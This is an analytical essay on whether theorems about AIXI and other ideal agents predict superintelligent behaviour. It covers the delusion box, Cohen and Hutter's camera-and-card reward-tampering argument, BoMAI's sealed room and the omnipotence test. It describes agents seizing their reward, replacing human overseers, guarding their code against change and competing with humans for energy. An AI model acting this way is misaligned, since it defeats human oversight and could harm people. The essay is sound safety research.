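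Eight million bits is also a lot by the standards of an exam. On a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, someone who is certain of every correct answer beats someone who gives each option a probability of 1/4 by 2 bits per question, or 2,000 bits. At that rate, it would take 4 million questions to use up the trained model's allowance. So the theorem doesn't rule out a trained model that gets full marks on every test anyone has time to set, while M does no better than guessing. M is very unlikely to do so badly, because the training program would have to contain millions of answers that M couldn't work out from the data, and engineers don't write training code like that. The proof doesn't establish this, since it depends on a judgement about engineers.

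Genewein and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but say that AIXI is guaranteed to come out ahead eventually as the set becomes broader. For prediction, dominance gives an idea of how long "eventually" might be. But it supports a slightly weaker guarantee than theirs, because M may never overtake its rival on a given sequence. The theorem only ensures that M doesn't fall behind by more than the allowance.

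The allowance limits the total, but the rival can use it at any time. Chernov and colleagues point out that M is too general for anyone to say anything useful about how well it predicts at a particular moment. A superintelligence might use its whole lead in the first weeks after training, and those could be the weeks that matter most. This is a serious gap when the question is about the first superintelligence rather than the long-run behaviour of all of them.

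### From predictions to rewards

Accurate probabilities are mostly useful for making decisions, and the guarantee extends to some of those. Suppose someone decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and each decision costs between 0 and 1 depending on the weather. In his 2003 paper on AIXI, Hutter compares a person who relies on M with a person who knows the true probabilities. If a computable process μ generates the weather, and the better-informed person can expect a total loss of L, the other's expected loss is larger by at most

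2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2√(L · ln 2 · K(μ))

For a process with a 100-bit description and an L of 10,000, the difference is at most about 1,800. Over a million days, that averages less than 0.002 a day.

Nobody can expect to do better than someone who knows the true probabilities. This result therefore limits every rival, including uncomputable ones, whereas dominance applies only to rivals that are computable or nearly so. But it assumes that the source of the data is computable, which dominance doesn't.

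The umbrella has no effect on the rain, but Hutter's guarantee no longer holds once an agent's choices change what happens next or what it gets to observe. One reason is that the agent can make irreversible mistakes. Another is that it can get poorer feedback. If M sees the picture from Chernov and colleagues' example once, it can predict the next copy. If it has to guess the picture and learns only whether each guess is right, it may have to try every possible picture.

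The same thing happens with a 20-bit password. A predictor that sees the password once can predict it from then on, but an agent that can only type in guesses may fail 1,048,575 times before it gets in. A rival could have the password built into its program, which would make the program 20 bits longer. Those extra bits would give it a lead of about 20 bits in a contest of prediction, but could save it more than a million attempts in a contest for reward.

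When AIXI acts, it is unbeatable only on average, in the sense that no agent can do better across all possible passwords than to try them one at a time. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that even on average, AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if its score is measured on the same reference machine that it uses. But a real superintelligence would face one particular password, and dominance puts no comparable limit on how much more reward than AIXI it could gain by trying the right one first.

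## The view that theorems about ideal agents predict how a superintelligence will behave

Some researchers think the study of ideal agents can show what a superintelligence would do to collect reward, even though theorems about prediction don't establish how much it could collect. They expect a capable enough reward-maximiser to take control of its own reward. The first arguments for this applied to agents modelled closely on AIXI. Later ones replaced AIXI's impossible abilities with weaker assumptions that a real machine might meet.

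### Exploratory engineering

Engineers can check whether an AI system is safe by testing it or by using formal methods to prove that it meets its specification, but both approaches need an existing system. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) proposed a way to study systems that nobody can build yet, and took their model from physics. In 1959 Richard Feynman pointed out that the known laws of physics would allow someone to write the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. No laboratory could do anything like it then, but in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler called analysis like Feynman's exploratory engineering.

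In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the confinement problem, the difficulty of stopping a program from leaking the data it works on. This gave security researchers time to work on the problem. Muehlhauser and Hibbard took his work as a precedent for AI. They hoped to get early warning of dangers by using the mathematical structure of whole classes of agents, such as all those that maximise a reward from the environment, to derive how those agents would behave.

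They concede that this stretches Drexler's idea. Feynman only had to show that tiny writing was possible, and one tiny Bible was enough to prove him right. A forecast of how superintelligent reward-maximisers will behave has to hold for machines of many designs, including whichever somebody builds first.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard also exclude AIXI itself, because it is uncomputable and so can't be built. They allow only variants that a computer could run in finite time, in environments with a finite amount of information. They accept that approximating AIXI may not be a good route to human-level AI, but say that the results they describe don't depend on infinite computation. That claim needs checking, because their main example comes from a paper whose agents don't have to be computable.

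### The delusion box

That paper is *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), by the computer scientists Ring and Orseau. They placed a device they called a delusion box between the world and an agent modelled on AIXI. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent observes only the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. There is no penalty for using it, and Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to think the box probably exists.

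They then compared four agents that differ in what they maximise. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 and arrives as part of its observations. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the reward per cycle it expects to earn without using it. Programming the box to report a reward of 1 is worth at least P, because it pays 1 if the box exists and at worst nothing if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

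P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.5 per cycle honestly will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. At 0.9 per cycle, the threshold is about 91%. Better performance on the real task raises the threshold, but an agent that earns less than full reward will still use the box once it is sure enough.

A goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations show it has reached some goal, and the value of success halves with each cycle of delay. Suppose the goal takes ten cycles to reach in the world, but the box can fake the right observations in three. The agent uses the box as soon as P exceeds 2^−7, or 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent, which gets a point for each correct prediction, programs the box to produce a predictable sequence.

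A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate worlds as it can. It learns nothing new about the world behind the box from observations it wrote itself, so the optimal version doesn't keep using the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may suit artificial general intelligence best, since it is the only one of the four that does what its designers intended. They don't show that people would be safe around a machine that treats them as a source of information.

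So far the agents risk nothing by deluding themselves. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In their simple case, the only possible replacement is a program that makes the box report a reward of 0 forever. A reward-maximiser does best by setting the box to report a reward of 1 and keeping its code intact. It then receives full reward in exactly those cycles in which its code has survived, so it acts just like an agent whose only aim is survival. It can also watch for threats, because it only has to fake the reward, not its other observations. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace everything they observe, so they can't see threats.

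Ring and Orseau call most of these results statements and arguments rather than theorems and proofs. The result about the reinforcement-learning agent needs few assumptions. A computable agent that believes in the box and compares the two values correctly will make the same choice, so Muehlhauser and Hibbard are right that the result doesn't depend on infinite computation. The survival result is weaker because it covers a special case of an agent that already knows its environment and has an infinitely fast machine to run its code. Ring and Orseau think it's reasonable to expect that a learning agent would come to behave similarly.

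*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which Muehlhauser co-wrote, suggests instead that a reward-maximiser may hijack its reward and never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. This description fits AIXI, whose environment can't overwrite its policy, but is less convincing for a machine that outperforms experts in nearly every field, including computer engineering. Still, a developer could well notice a weaker machine faking its reward and switch it off long before it became superintelligent.

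### Replacing the people who give the reward

A real machine may have nothing like a delusion box, but its reward must still come from a source such as a sensor or a person pressing a button. Dewey (2011) argues in *Learning What to Value* that AIXI-like agents will generally find and modify the parts of the environment that generate their rewards. Muehlhauser and Hibbard give the example of an agent that depends on human users for its reward and tries to replace them with a mechanism that rewards it more reliably.

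The argument follows from AIXI's equation, which maximises only total reward. Designers may give the reward only when the agent has done a task, but the task doesn't appear in the equation. Suppose a user forgets to press the reward button one time in ten. An agent that always does its task earns an average of 0.9 per cycle, but it would earn 1 if a machine held the button down. Over 10,000 cycles, the machine would add 1,000 in reward, minus whatever reward the agent loses by arranging this. If the user forgets only one time in a hundred, the gain falls to 100. More careful users therefore weaken the incentive without removing it. An agent that can't affect the button, or doesn't know that it can, would continue with its task.

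Dewey's proposed solution was a class of agents he called value learners. The designers specify what counts as evidence about people's preferences, and the agent tries to satisfy the preferences the evidence points to. Hibbard proposed defining the agent's utility function, which measures how good an outcome is, in terms of its internal model of the world. If a cleaning robot of this type covered its camera with a photograph of a tidy room, the room in its model would still be dirty, so it would gain nothing. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that such an agent needs an accurate model, but points out that an agent without one has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

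These proposals narrow what the earlier results can predict. Hijacking is the best policy for agents that maximise their reward, or some other quantity that depends only on what they observe. It doesn't follow that every capable agent will do it.

### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would intervene in how its reward is provided, even if it had to work out for itself what the reward depended on. Cohen and Hutter explained the idea for general readers in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

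Everything the agent has experienced fits two hypotheses. Its reward might be the number on the box, which is what the designers want it to believe, or the number the camera records. These numbers have always been the same. The agent can test the hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, and it learns that the box doesn't matter. From then on, it tries to make sure the camera records a 1 forever.

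The test can be worth running even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%, and it has a million cycles left. If the hypothesis is true, a card with a 1 on it will raise the agent's reward by 0.4 in every later cycle. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000,000, or 4,000, so the agent should run the test even if it loses a whole cycle's reward of 0.6.

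Cohen and Hutter then argue that once the card is in place, the agent can still make its reward slightly safer by protecting the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might want to take the card away. More energy always helps a little, so the agent would compete with humans for all the usable energy on Earth. Cohen and Hutter conclude that if the agent won, humans would have none left to survive on.

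### What the argument assumes

For AIXI, most of the steps follow automatically. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) point out in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If that hypothesis is true, AIXI will probably come to believe it. If there is also some way to take over the world and fix the reward at its maximum, AIXI will find it and use it.

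A real machine can't consider every hypothesis or find every plan. The 2022 argument therefore needs assumptions about what an advanced agent can do, and Cohen lists six in a later essay, *AI X-risk greater than 35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Some mainly concern the agent's competence, and others depend on how people design it and where they put it.

| Assumption | Mainly concerns | A case where it fails |
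|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a human | Competence | It pursues a fixed goal and never asks what produces its reward |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them | Competence | Its training keeps it close to what a human would do |
| It has no large bias against the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees | Design | It has only ever encountered chess boards |
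| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | Design | It plans only a short way ahead, or has stopped learning |
| If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Design | Its surroundings make interference impossible |
| It can beat a less capable agent at any game that it is possible to win | Competence | Humans can still outwit it |

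The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to interfere with its reward. The fifth makes interference possible, and the sixth lets it succeed even when people try to stop it. If any one of them is false, the argument for catastrophe fails, though in some cases the agent would still try to interfere.

The assumption about hypotheses is the most disputed. Some AI safety researchers think that reinforcement learning could produce an agent that never tries to maximise reward. For example, a chess program that aims only to win will collect plenty of reward without considering where it comes from. Cohen accepts this for chess, but asks how such an agent would cope with a series of unfamiliar video games if it could play each one only 50 times. To do well, it would have to use the rewards to work out what counts as success, then pursue that. He thinks an agent that learned this strategy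 for games would discover that it works elsewhere too. His example shows that some tasks require an agent to investigate its reward. Whether the agent would do the same in the rest of its behaviour depends on how training generalises, which an argument about successful strategies can't settle.

The assumption of rational learning may also fail, because some designs deliberately limit how hard the agent optimises. Cohen has constructed a pessimistic agent that avoids this assumption in theory. Another design, the quantiliser, picks at random from the better actions that a human might plausibly take, although Cohen worries that this limits its ability. An agent that only imitates people has even less reason to experiment on its reward. Cohen and Hutter, who both contributed to the 2022 warning, don't extend it to every kind of advanced AI. They argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially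 Safe* that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction.

Whether a bias against the camera hypothesis deters the agent from testing it depends on how long the agent has to benefit from the test. If the camera hypothesis takes 10 bits more to describe than its rival, the universal prior makes it 1,024 times less likely, but the test in the example above is still worth about 390. With 20 extra bits, the test is worth only about 0.38, less than the 0.6 the agent gives up to run it. For an agent that knows nothing except chess, describing the Earth and a computer that runs the game takes far more bits than describing a chessboard. Cohen expects most economically useful agents to need a model of the real world anyway, and adding the camera to such a model takes few extra bits.

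Shortening the agent's horizon has a similar effect. With ten cycles left and a 1% chance that the camera hypothesis is true, the test gains about 0.04 and loses 0.6, so the agent leaves the camera alone. An agent that has stopped learning can't benefit from the test. But Cohen thinks many developers will want agents that plan for the long term and keep learning, because such agents will be more useful.

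### An agent with nothing to gain from power

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter had already combined a short horizon with a physical barrier in a variant of AIXI called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and maximizes only its reward in the current episode. The episode ends if the operator opens the door, so BoMAI can't affect the outside world until it has received all the reward it maximizes. It therefore has no incentive to seek power outside the room, which makes it an exception to the thesis that agents with almost any goal tend to seek power.

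BoMAI also learns by sometimes letting a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode. The probability that it hands over control is proportional to how much it expects to learn, up to a maximum of 1. Because it starts with finite uncertainty, it can't keep learning large amounts forever, so it relies on the mentor less and less. Cohen and colleagues proved that, if its set of hypotheses includes the truth, BoMAI eventually collects reward at least as well as the mentor, which guarantees human-level performance but not superintelligence.

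The safety result also holds only in the long run, because early on BoMAI might wrongly believe that events outside the room can change its reward. Cohen and colleagues gave it a prior that penalises hypotheses for the memory they use, which should favour models that omit the outside world. Their proof that BoMAI eventually abandons any such false belief depends on a formal assumption that they could support only with experiments. Like other ideal agents of this kind, BoMAI is impossible to run, but it shows that a small change to AIXI's goal and surroundings can reverse the prediction about the agent's behaviour.

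So the case for a catastrophe depends partly on what developers choose to build. Cohen's essay estimates humanity's chance of survival, using numbers he deliberately biased towards optimism. He supposes that at least ten groups run extremely advanced agents without trying to avoid his assumptions, and gives a 10% chance that all of those agents violate at least one assumption anyway. He adds this to the other routes to survival, such as laws that ban dangerous designs, and reaches a total of at most 61%. These estimates are one researcher's judgements about developers and governments, and they don't follow from the mathematics of ideal agents.

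A separate problem is that the first superintelligence might not satisfy the assumption about winning games. Cohen applies his conclusion only to an AI that could take over the world if it tried, and he doesn't expect merely human-level systems to be that capable. A system could outperform large groups of experts at research and still depend on people to run its power stations and replace its chips. It might then have a strong incentive to seize its reward but not yet be able to do so safely.

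### Convergence towards AIXI

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) notes that language models have tampered with their rewards in experiments under constructed conditions. That alone doesn't make them approximations of AIXI. AIXI Labs, a London non-profit that announced its launch in July 2026, hopes to establish a closer connection between the two. It studies the risks of advanced AI through variants of AIXI. According to a job advertisement from the organisation, its three-person core team consists of founder Cole Wyeth, research scientist Aram Ebtekar and research director Hutter.

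The founders believe that reinforcement-learning agents that have long horizons and continue to learn "converge towards some version of AIXI as they become increasingly powerful". If so, AIXI's behaviour would be evidence about powerful machines even if nobody set out to copy it. The founders plan to derive risks and safety measures from the theory, then test them on agents based on language models. They hope that conclusions that hold in both the general theory and these experiments will also hold for more capable systems.

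They also write that the convergence claim needs to be made more rigorous, and that they are unsure what path real agents would take and how closely those agents would come to resemble AIXI. One open question is how to model an embedded agent that reasons about itself while it improves. AIXI starts out optimal, so it has no such stage. Another is how limits on computation and model size affect the preference for simple hypotheses. A real machine has too little time to rank hypotheses as the universal prior does, because that prior ignores running time and can give a short program that takes a trillion years to run more weight than a longer one that finishes in a second.

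The other two questions concern the ideal itself. The universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs print part of a sequence and then run forever without printing more. The founders ask how an ideal predictor should turn these numbers into proper probabilities. They also ask whether any other predictor that an algorithm can approach in the limit is superior to Solomonoff's. If so, increasingly powerful agents might converge towards that predictor instead.

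A commenter on the announcement thought it plausible that mathematicians could define a sequence of agents that approaches something like AIXI, but much less clear that the methods companies actually use will produce such a sequence. This is partly because developers use reward as a signal to shape behaviour and will change their methods if it stops working. The founders' four questions mostly concern the mathematics, so answering them all would not establish which agents companies will build.

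## The view that the ideal clarifies safety problems without describing the first system

Theorems about AIXI could be useful even if no company ever builds anything like it. Some researchers study AIXI to clarify the problem of making a superintelligence safe. They don't need to assume that the first superintelligence will resemble AIXI, so most objections to using it for forecasts don't apply to their work. But they still have to show that a problem stated for an impossible machine is the same one engineers will face with a real machine.

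### Unlimited computing power

Yudkowsky calls this method *unbounded analysis*. He holds that people don't yet understand a problem if they can't state a program that would solve it given unlimited computing power.

His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly argued that it had a person inside, but he also claimed that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position doesn't dictate the next move and the opponent is free to choose the reply. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an exhaustive search that would play chess perfectly, though Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 47 years later. Better gears wouldn't have helped Poe, because he didn't know what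 a chess machine would have to compute. Shannon did know, but he needed shortcuts because the full search was too long to run.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI safety, use the same example in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They add that it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program before understanding the search that its shortcuts replace.

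Mathematical notation can hide this kind of confusion. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who says that a chess program should choose the move with the most "ideal goodness" and represents that quality with a symbol. A programmer could write code that displays the board and picks moves at random until someone supplies the part that calculates goodness. But nobody can supply that part, because the philosopher never explained what makes a move good. The programmer could have discovered this much sooner by trying to write the program on a whiteboard, for a computer of any size.

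Yudkowsky then applies the rule to AI. He thinks a simple program would behave superintelligently on a large enough computer if it only had to maximise a reward signal, was not part of its environment and never had to modify itself. That program is roughly AIXI, with a limit on how much computing its environment can do. But he says nobody knows how to write a benevolent AI for the same computer. If he is right, faster hardware won't solve the safety problem by itself.

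Machine learning is consistent with Yudkowsky's rule. Engineers have trained networks to recognise cats even though nobody can write down the rules for doing so, but the problem has an unbounded solution, which is to try every program up to some length and keep the shortest one that labels a large collection of photographs correctly. Engineers can state this solution because they can check the labels. The equivalent for safety would be to search for the program whose behaviour people rate most highly, but that program might be one that is very good at deceiving the people who rate it. Safety research seems to lack a test that only a safe program would pass.

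AIXI helped clarify the problem of agents seizing control of their reward because Hutter had defined AIXI completely. Yudkowsky notes that when critics pointed out that it would try to do this, nobody could reply, "Oh, I didn't mean that". He also suggests that powerful agents may have fewer quirks than weak ones, just as modern chess programs seem less odd to human players than early ones did. That is a forecast about real machines, and the rest of his method doesn't depend on it.

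### The smallest model that contains the problem

With unlimited computation, chess has a natural solution, but it's less obvious which ideal agent to study for AI safety. According to AIXI Labs, its founder Cole Wyeth provisionally takes the "modest stance" that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problem of getting a superintelligence to act as people intend. His stance doesn't require powerful agents to converge towards AIXI, although the organisation's founders believe they do.

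AIXI Labs argues that simpler models leave out something essential, namely traps, which are mistakes that nobody can undo. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI Labs thinks the central question is how to teach an agent to act on our behalf without letting it corrupt the teaching. An agent that permanently disables its teachers has fallen into a trap, so a theory without traps can't describe that failure.

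The organisation would rather study efficient algorithms that are proven to work in such general worlds, but it doesn't have any. It thinks requiring an algorithm to be fast even in the worst case is too strict, because AI has historically succeeded by learning shortcuts for problems that are intractable in the worst case.

Nobody has proved that AIXI is the simplest suitable model. A world with two doors and a fatal drop behind one of them is far simpler and still contains a trap. It doesn't contain an agent that can work out where its reward comes from, but a model of intermediate complexity might. The modest stance is a judgement about which model is worth studying, and someone could refute it by finding a simpler model that raises the same difficulties.

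Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, uses AIXI as a starting point, and her learning-theoretic agenda is largely a list of its faults and ways to fix them. One fault is that AIXI needs unlimited computing power. Another is that its goal depends only on what it observes, whereas a person can want fewer people to have malaria without ever meeting anyone who has it.

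Another problem on Kosoy's list applies to every learning algorithm, not only AIXI. Researchers usually want a guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually do nearly as well as the best policy in whichever world it faces. Suppose that in one world, action A leads to a reward of +1 forever and action B to −1 forever, while in another world the results are reversed. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, and it can't reverse its choice. Whichever action it picks, it gets −1 forever in one of the two worlds. No algorithm can satisfy the usual guarantee in both, so Kosoy wants to replace it. This limits a superintelligence of any design, and researchers could find the limit without knowing how anyone will build one.

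Kosoy also argues that safety researchers need to explain every important part of agency. If an AI lacks one of these parts, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If it has the part and nobody understands why, it is probably unsafe, because safe designs are rare and people are unlikely to find one by accident. The argument is persuasive only if partial understanding isn't enough. People built reliable bridges for centuries before they had a theory of forces, though they could learn from bridges that collapsed.

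### The omnipotence test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky uses an even more powerful ideal to check safety plans. He imagines that an AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then cause a catastrophe, he thinks its designers should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure the AI will never have such powers. Similarly, if NASA discovered that an alignment of four planets would make a rocket's engines explode, its engineers would conclude that the code was handling some general case incorrectly, even if the next alignment was a century away.

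For example, suppose programmers plan to watch an AI for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see one. This plan assumes the AI can't become dangerous faster than a person can react. Yudkowsky would prefer an AI that notices when it has gained a new ability and pauses until someone approves using that ability. He also objects to any AI that searches for ways around its security measures, even if the search will probably find nothing. Physical barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, are a backup in case the design fails.

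Engineers don't usually demand this much. A bridge that would collapse under an infinite weight isn't faulty, because engineers know roughly what will cross it. Yudkowsky answers that nobody can be confident about the upper limit of an advanced agent's power. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment that supports his claim. Researchers used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. Someone listing the circuit's abilities beforehand would probably have left out radio reception.

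A commenter on Arbital, a website that carried Yudkowsky's test, questioned whether an AI made of many subsystems must remain safe if only one of them becomes omniscient. The commenter thought this would be desirable but ambitious, and didn't expect such large differences in power to develop unnoticed. In reply, someone insisted that the AI should detect when one part gets too far ahead and then limit that part or shut down. They mostly disagreed about whether designers may rely on a failure being unlikely. If every design fails the test, designers may have to rely on some failures being unlikely, and the test doesn't identify which failures matter most.

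Designers can use AIXI as a less demanding test, because it isn't omniscient. They can ask whether a safeguard would hold against an agent that makes perfect use of its evidence and has unlimited time to think. Much of the encryption on the internet would fail, because it relies on the difficulty of calculating a private key from a published one, and AIXI can do any calculation. A password chosen by 128 coin flips would do much better, though an omniscient agent would already know it. If AIXI could only enter guesses, at a billion per second, it would need more than 10^21 years on average to find the password.

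Safeguards can survive this test if they keep information from the system, but not if they rely on its limited computing power. Even a good password fails if the system can trick someone into revealing it.

### A proof about a boxed agent

An ideal agent can also make a proof of safety possible. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that "future AI" is too vague to analyse formally, so they replace it with a definite algorithm, BoMAI. This is the agent in a sealed room that has nothing to gain from the outside world because its episode ends when the door opens.

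When Cohen and colleagues tried to turn this argument into a proof, they found a gap. The computer stores BoMAI's rewards in memory that someone could later alter, so BoMAI might consider tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that would change the stored numbers. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, BoMAI's experience fits two models equally well. In one, its reward is the number the operator gives, and in the other, it is the number the computer has stored. An agent that believes the second model may have a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen and colleagues concluded that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't by itself show that an agent will behave well.

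BoMAI addresses this problem by penalizing memory. It multiplies a model's starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each extra memory cell the model uses during an episode. A model that needs ten extra cells starts with 1/1,024 of the weight it would otherwise have if β is 1/2, and one ten-billionth if β is 1/10.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on anything that the agent's actions in that episode cause outside the room. They proved that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on benign models for good approaches 1. The proof combines two results and an assumption:

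- BoMAI's preferred model eventually predicts accurately.
- If the penalty is severe enough, the preferred model very probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate model needs.
- Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than this, because it has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room.

A model that is accurate and uses no more memory than necessary must therefore be benign.

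In the 2021 version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for the assumption in ten standard control tasks. Successful neural networks generally used more memory when the task had more variables. The smallest successful network for a car task with two variables had 20 units in its widest layer, while the one for a walking robot with 24 variables had 400. This is weak support, because the assumption compares two models of the same room, one of which also includes the outside world. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing that comparison next and don't claim to have settled the matter.

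Cohen and colleagues hope that BoMAI's safety features will be useful once someone develops a practical general intelligence. They compare BoMAI to minimax, the method of planning for an opponent's best replies, and think nobody could have conceived of the game-playing program AlphaZero without minimax. Engineers could copy the short episodes easily and the sealed room with some effort. The proof is much harder to apply to a practical system, because it requires that one of the models BoMAI considers be an accurate model of the entire world.

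Soares and Fallenstein say that formally understanding a safe system requires knowing exactly what problem it should solve and why that particular system will solve it. They think researchers can work on the first part now, but that the second has to wait for practical designs. BoMAI contributes to the first part, but engineers who copied its room would still have to show why their particular system would solve the problem.

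### When an overestimate is reckless

In their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would keep doing its task even if it became omniscient, because it would know that it had nothing to gain outside the room. But it would fail Yudkowsky's full test. If BoMAI could bring about any outcome directly, the walls wouldn't confine it, and it could interfere with the operator during the episode.

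Using AIXI to stand in for a real system almost certainly overestimates the system. This error is more dangerous when safety depends on the system doing something well than when it depends on the system being unable to do something. A bank that overestimates burglars may spend too much on its vault, but a hospital that overestimates its nurses' ability to read bad handwriting may poison a patient.

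Designers of AI safety plans who assume that an AI could defeat any barrier AIXI could defeat may waste money, but they won't weaken their barriers. It is much riskier to assume that an AI will understand its users' wishes as well as an ideal agent would after seeing the same evidence. Even if one of Dewey's value learners would work well with unlimited computing power, a real one might act on a misunderstanding for years, and its designers couldn't foresee this from the proof for the ideal version.

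An AI that is helping might also be hostile, so it isn't enough to overestimate AIs that might be hostile and underestimate those that are helping. Overestimating a hostile AI can also hide a danger. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI might threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. They don't think this is very dangerous, because BoMAI can only affect the outside world through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing there. A highly capable agent would realise this and probably not bother, but a less capable one might try, and a frightened operator might give in.

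Yudkowsky's preferred design also relies partly on the AI's competence, because an AI that pauses whenever it gains a new ability must first notice the change. He thinks such changes ought to be detectable, but an AI could miss one and still be able to use the new ability. Designers therefore need to check that the AI is safe when it is less capable than they expect, as well as when it is more capable.

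Checking both extremes can miss the most dangerous stage. At first, BoMAI knows too little about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Eventually, if the theorem applies, it learns that such plans would not increase its reward. In between, it could know enough to carry out a plan while still believing that the plan would increase its reward.

Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to avoid this stage because the human mentor can quickly teach it that opening the door ends its reward, while it should take much longer to understand the outside world, which it never observes directly. This seems plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover the order in which BoMAI learns these facts. The first superintelligence could well be at this intermediate stage, able to cause great harm but without the accurate beliefs that the safety proof relies on.

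### Solving the wrong problem

This work could be wasted if the ideal agent solves the wrong problem. Soares and Fallenstein make this criticism of the Legg-Hutter score, because the agents that score highest are likely to be those that control their own observations. An agent that maximized the score perfectly would be a disaster for people who wanted it to change the world.

The commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement made a similar objection. Since developers use reward as a signal of what they want, the commenter thinks the right model is an assistance game, in which a machine tries to help a person but has to learn what would help from the person's behaviour. AIXI doesn't solve that game, so its failures may reveal little about systems that do.

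Defenders of unbounded analysis can reply that critics found the mistake because the theory was precise. Yudkowsky advises researchers who dislike an unbounded solution to say exactly what it leaves out, then require the next solution to include it. Suppose someone wants an AI to design a successor that keeps the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the AI could simulate the successor exactly and check everything it will do. But the AI would have to be larger than its successor to do this, and real designers want successors that are more capable. The next solution must therefore let the AI trust a successor whose actions it can't predict in detail. Yudkowsky considers an AI that tries to do this by proving theorems about its successor, and says nobody knows how to make that work even with unlimited computing power.

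Soares and Fallenstein revise the Legg-Hutter problem in the same way. They propose scoring an agent on what happens in the world instead of on what it observes. But then the designers have to specify which parts of the agent's model of the world correspond to the things people care about. Even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, is hard to state if the designers define diamond in terms of atoms and the agent's model uses quantum physics. This problem is much closer to that of getting a machine to do what people want, and Soares and Fallenstein reached it by working out what was wrong with the earlier version.

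Researchers can also appear to fix a model without doing so. AIXI's equation cannot represent actions that damage the agent's own hardware. Yudkowsky points out that adding a term for "the value of all such effects" only names the problem unless the researcher also explains how to calculate that value.

I think the reply works for omissions that somebody has noticed, but it is weaker for the rest. The chess example makes the method look more reliable than it is, because Shannon had the complete rules and an exact definition of checkmate, so he could be sure he was solving the right problem. Nobody has an equivalent definition of a good outcome for humanity, and a researcher can't run an unbounded program to find out what it would do wrong.

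The commenter suggests that researchers could make the analysis more convincing by constructing a series of agents that get better and better at the assistance game, starting with ones that resemble today's systems, and showing that a later agent begins to ignore what people are trying to tell it. That would connect AIXI's failure to the kind of system developers are trying to build.

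## The view that real systems will differ too much for the ideal to be evidence

Some critics accept the theorems about AIXI but think companies build real AI systems by such different methods, and for such different purposes, that the theorems are no guide to how a first superintelligence will behave.

### Where successful AI came from

Engineers built the leading AI systems from ideas that worked in practice, and none of these systems began as a computable approximation of AIXI. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples, in 1958, two years before Solomonoff first presented his theory of induction. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, to translate text better and train networks faster. Few of the engineers who adopted these ideas had AIXI in mind.

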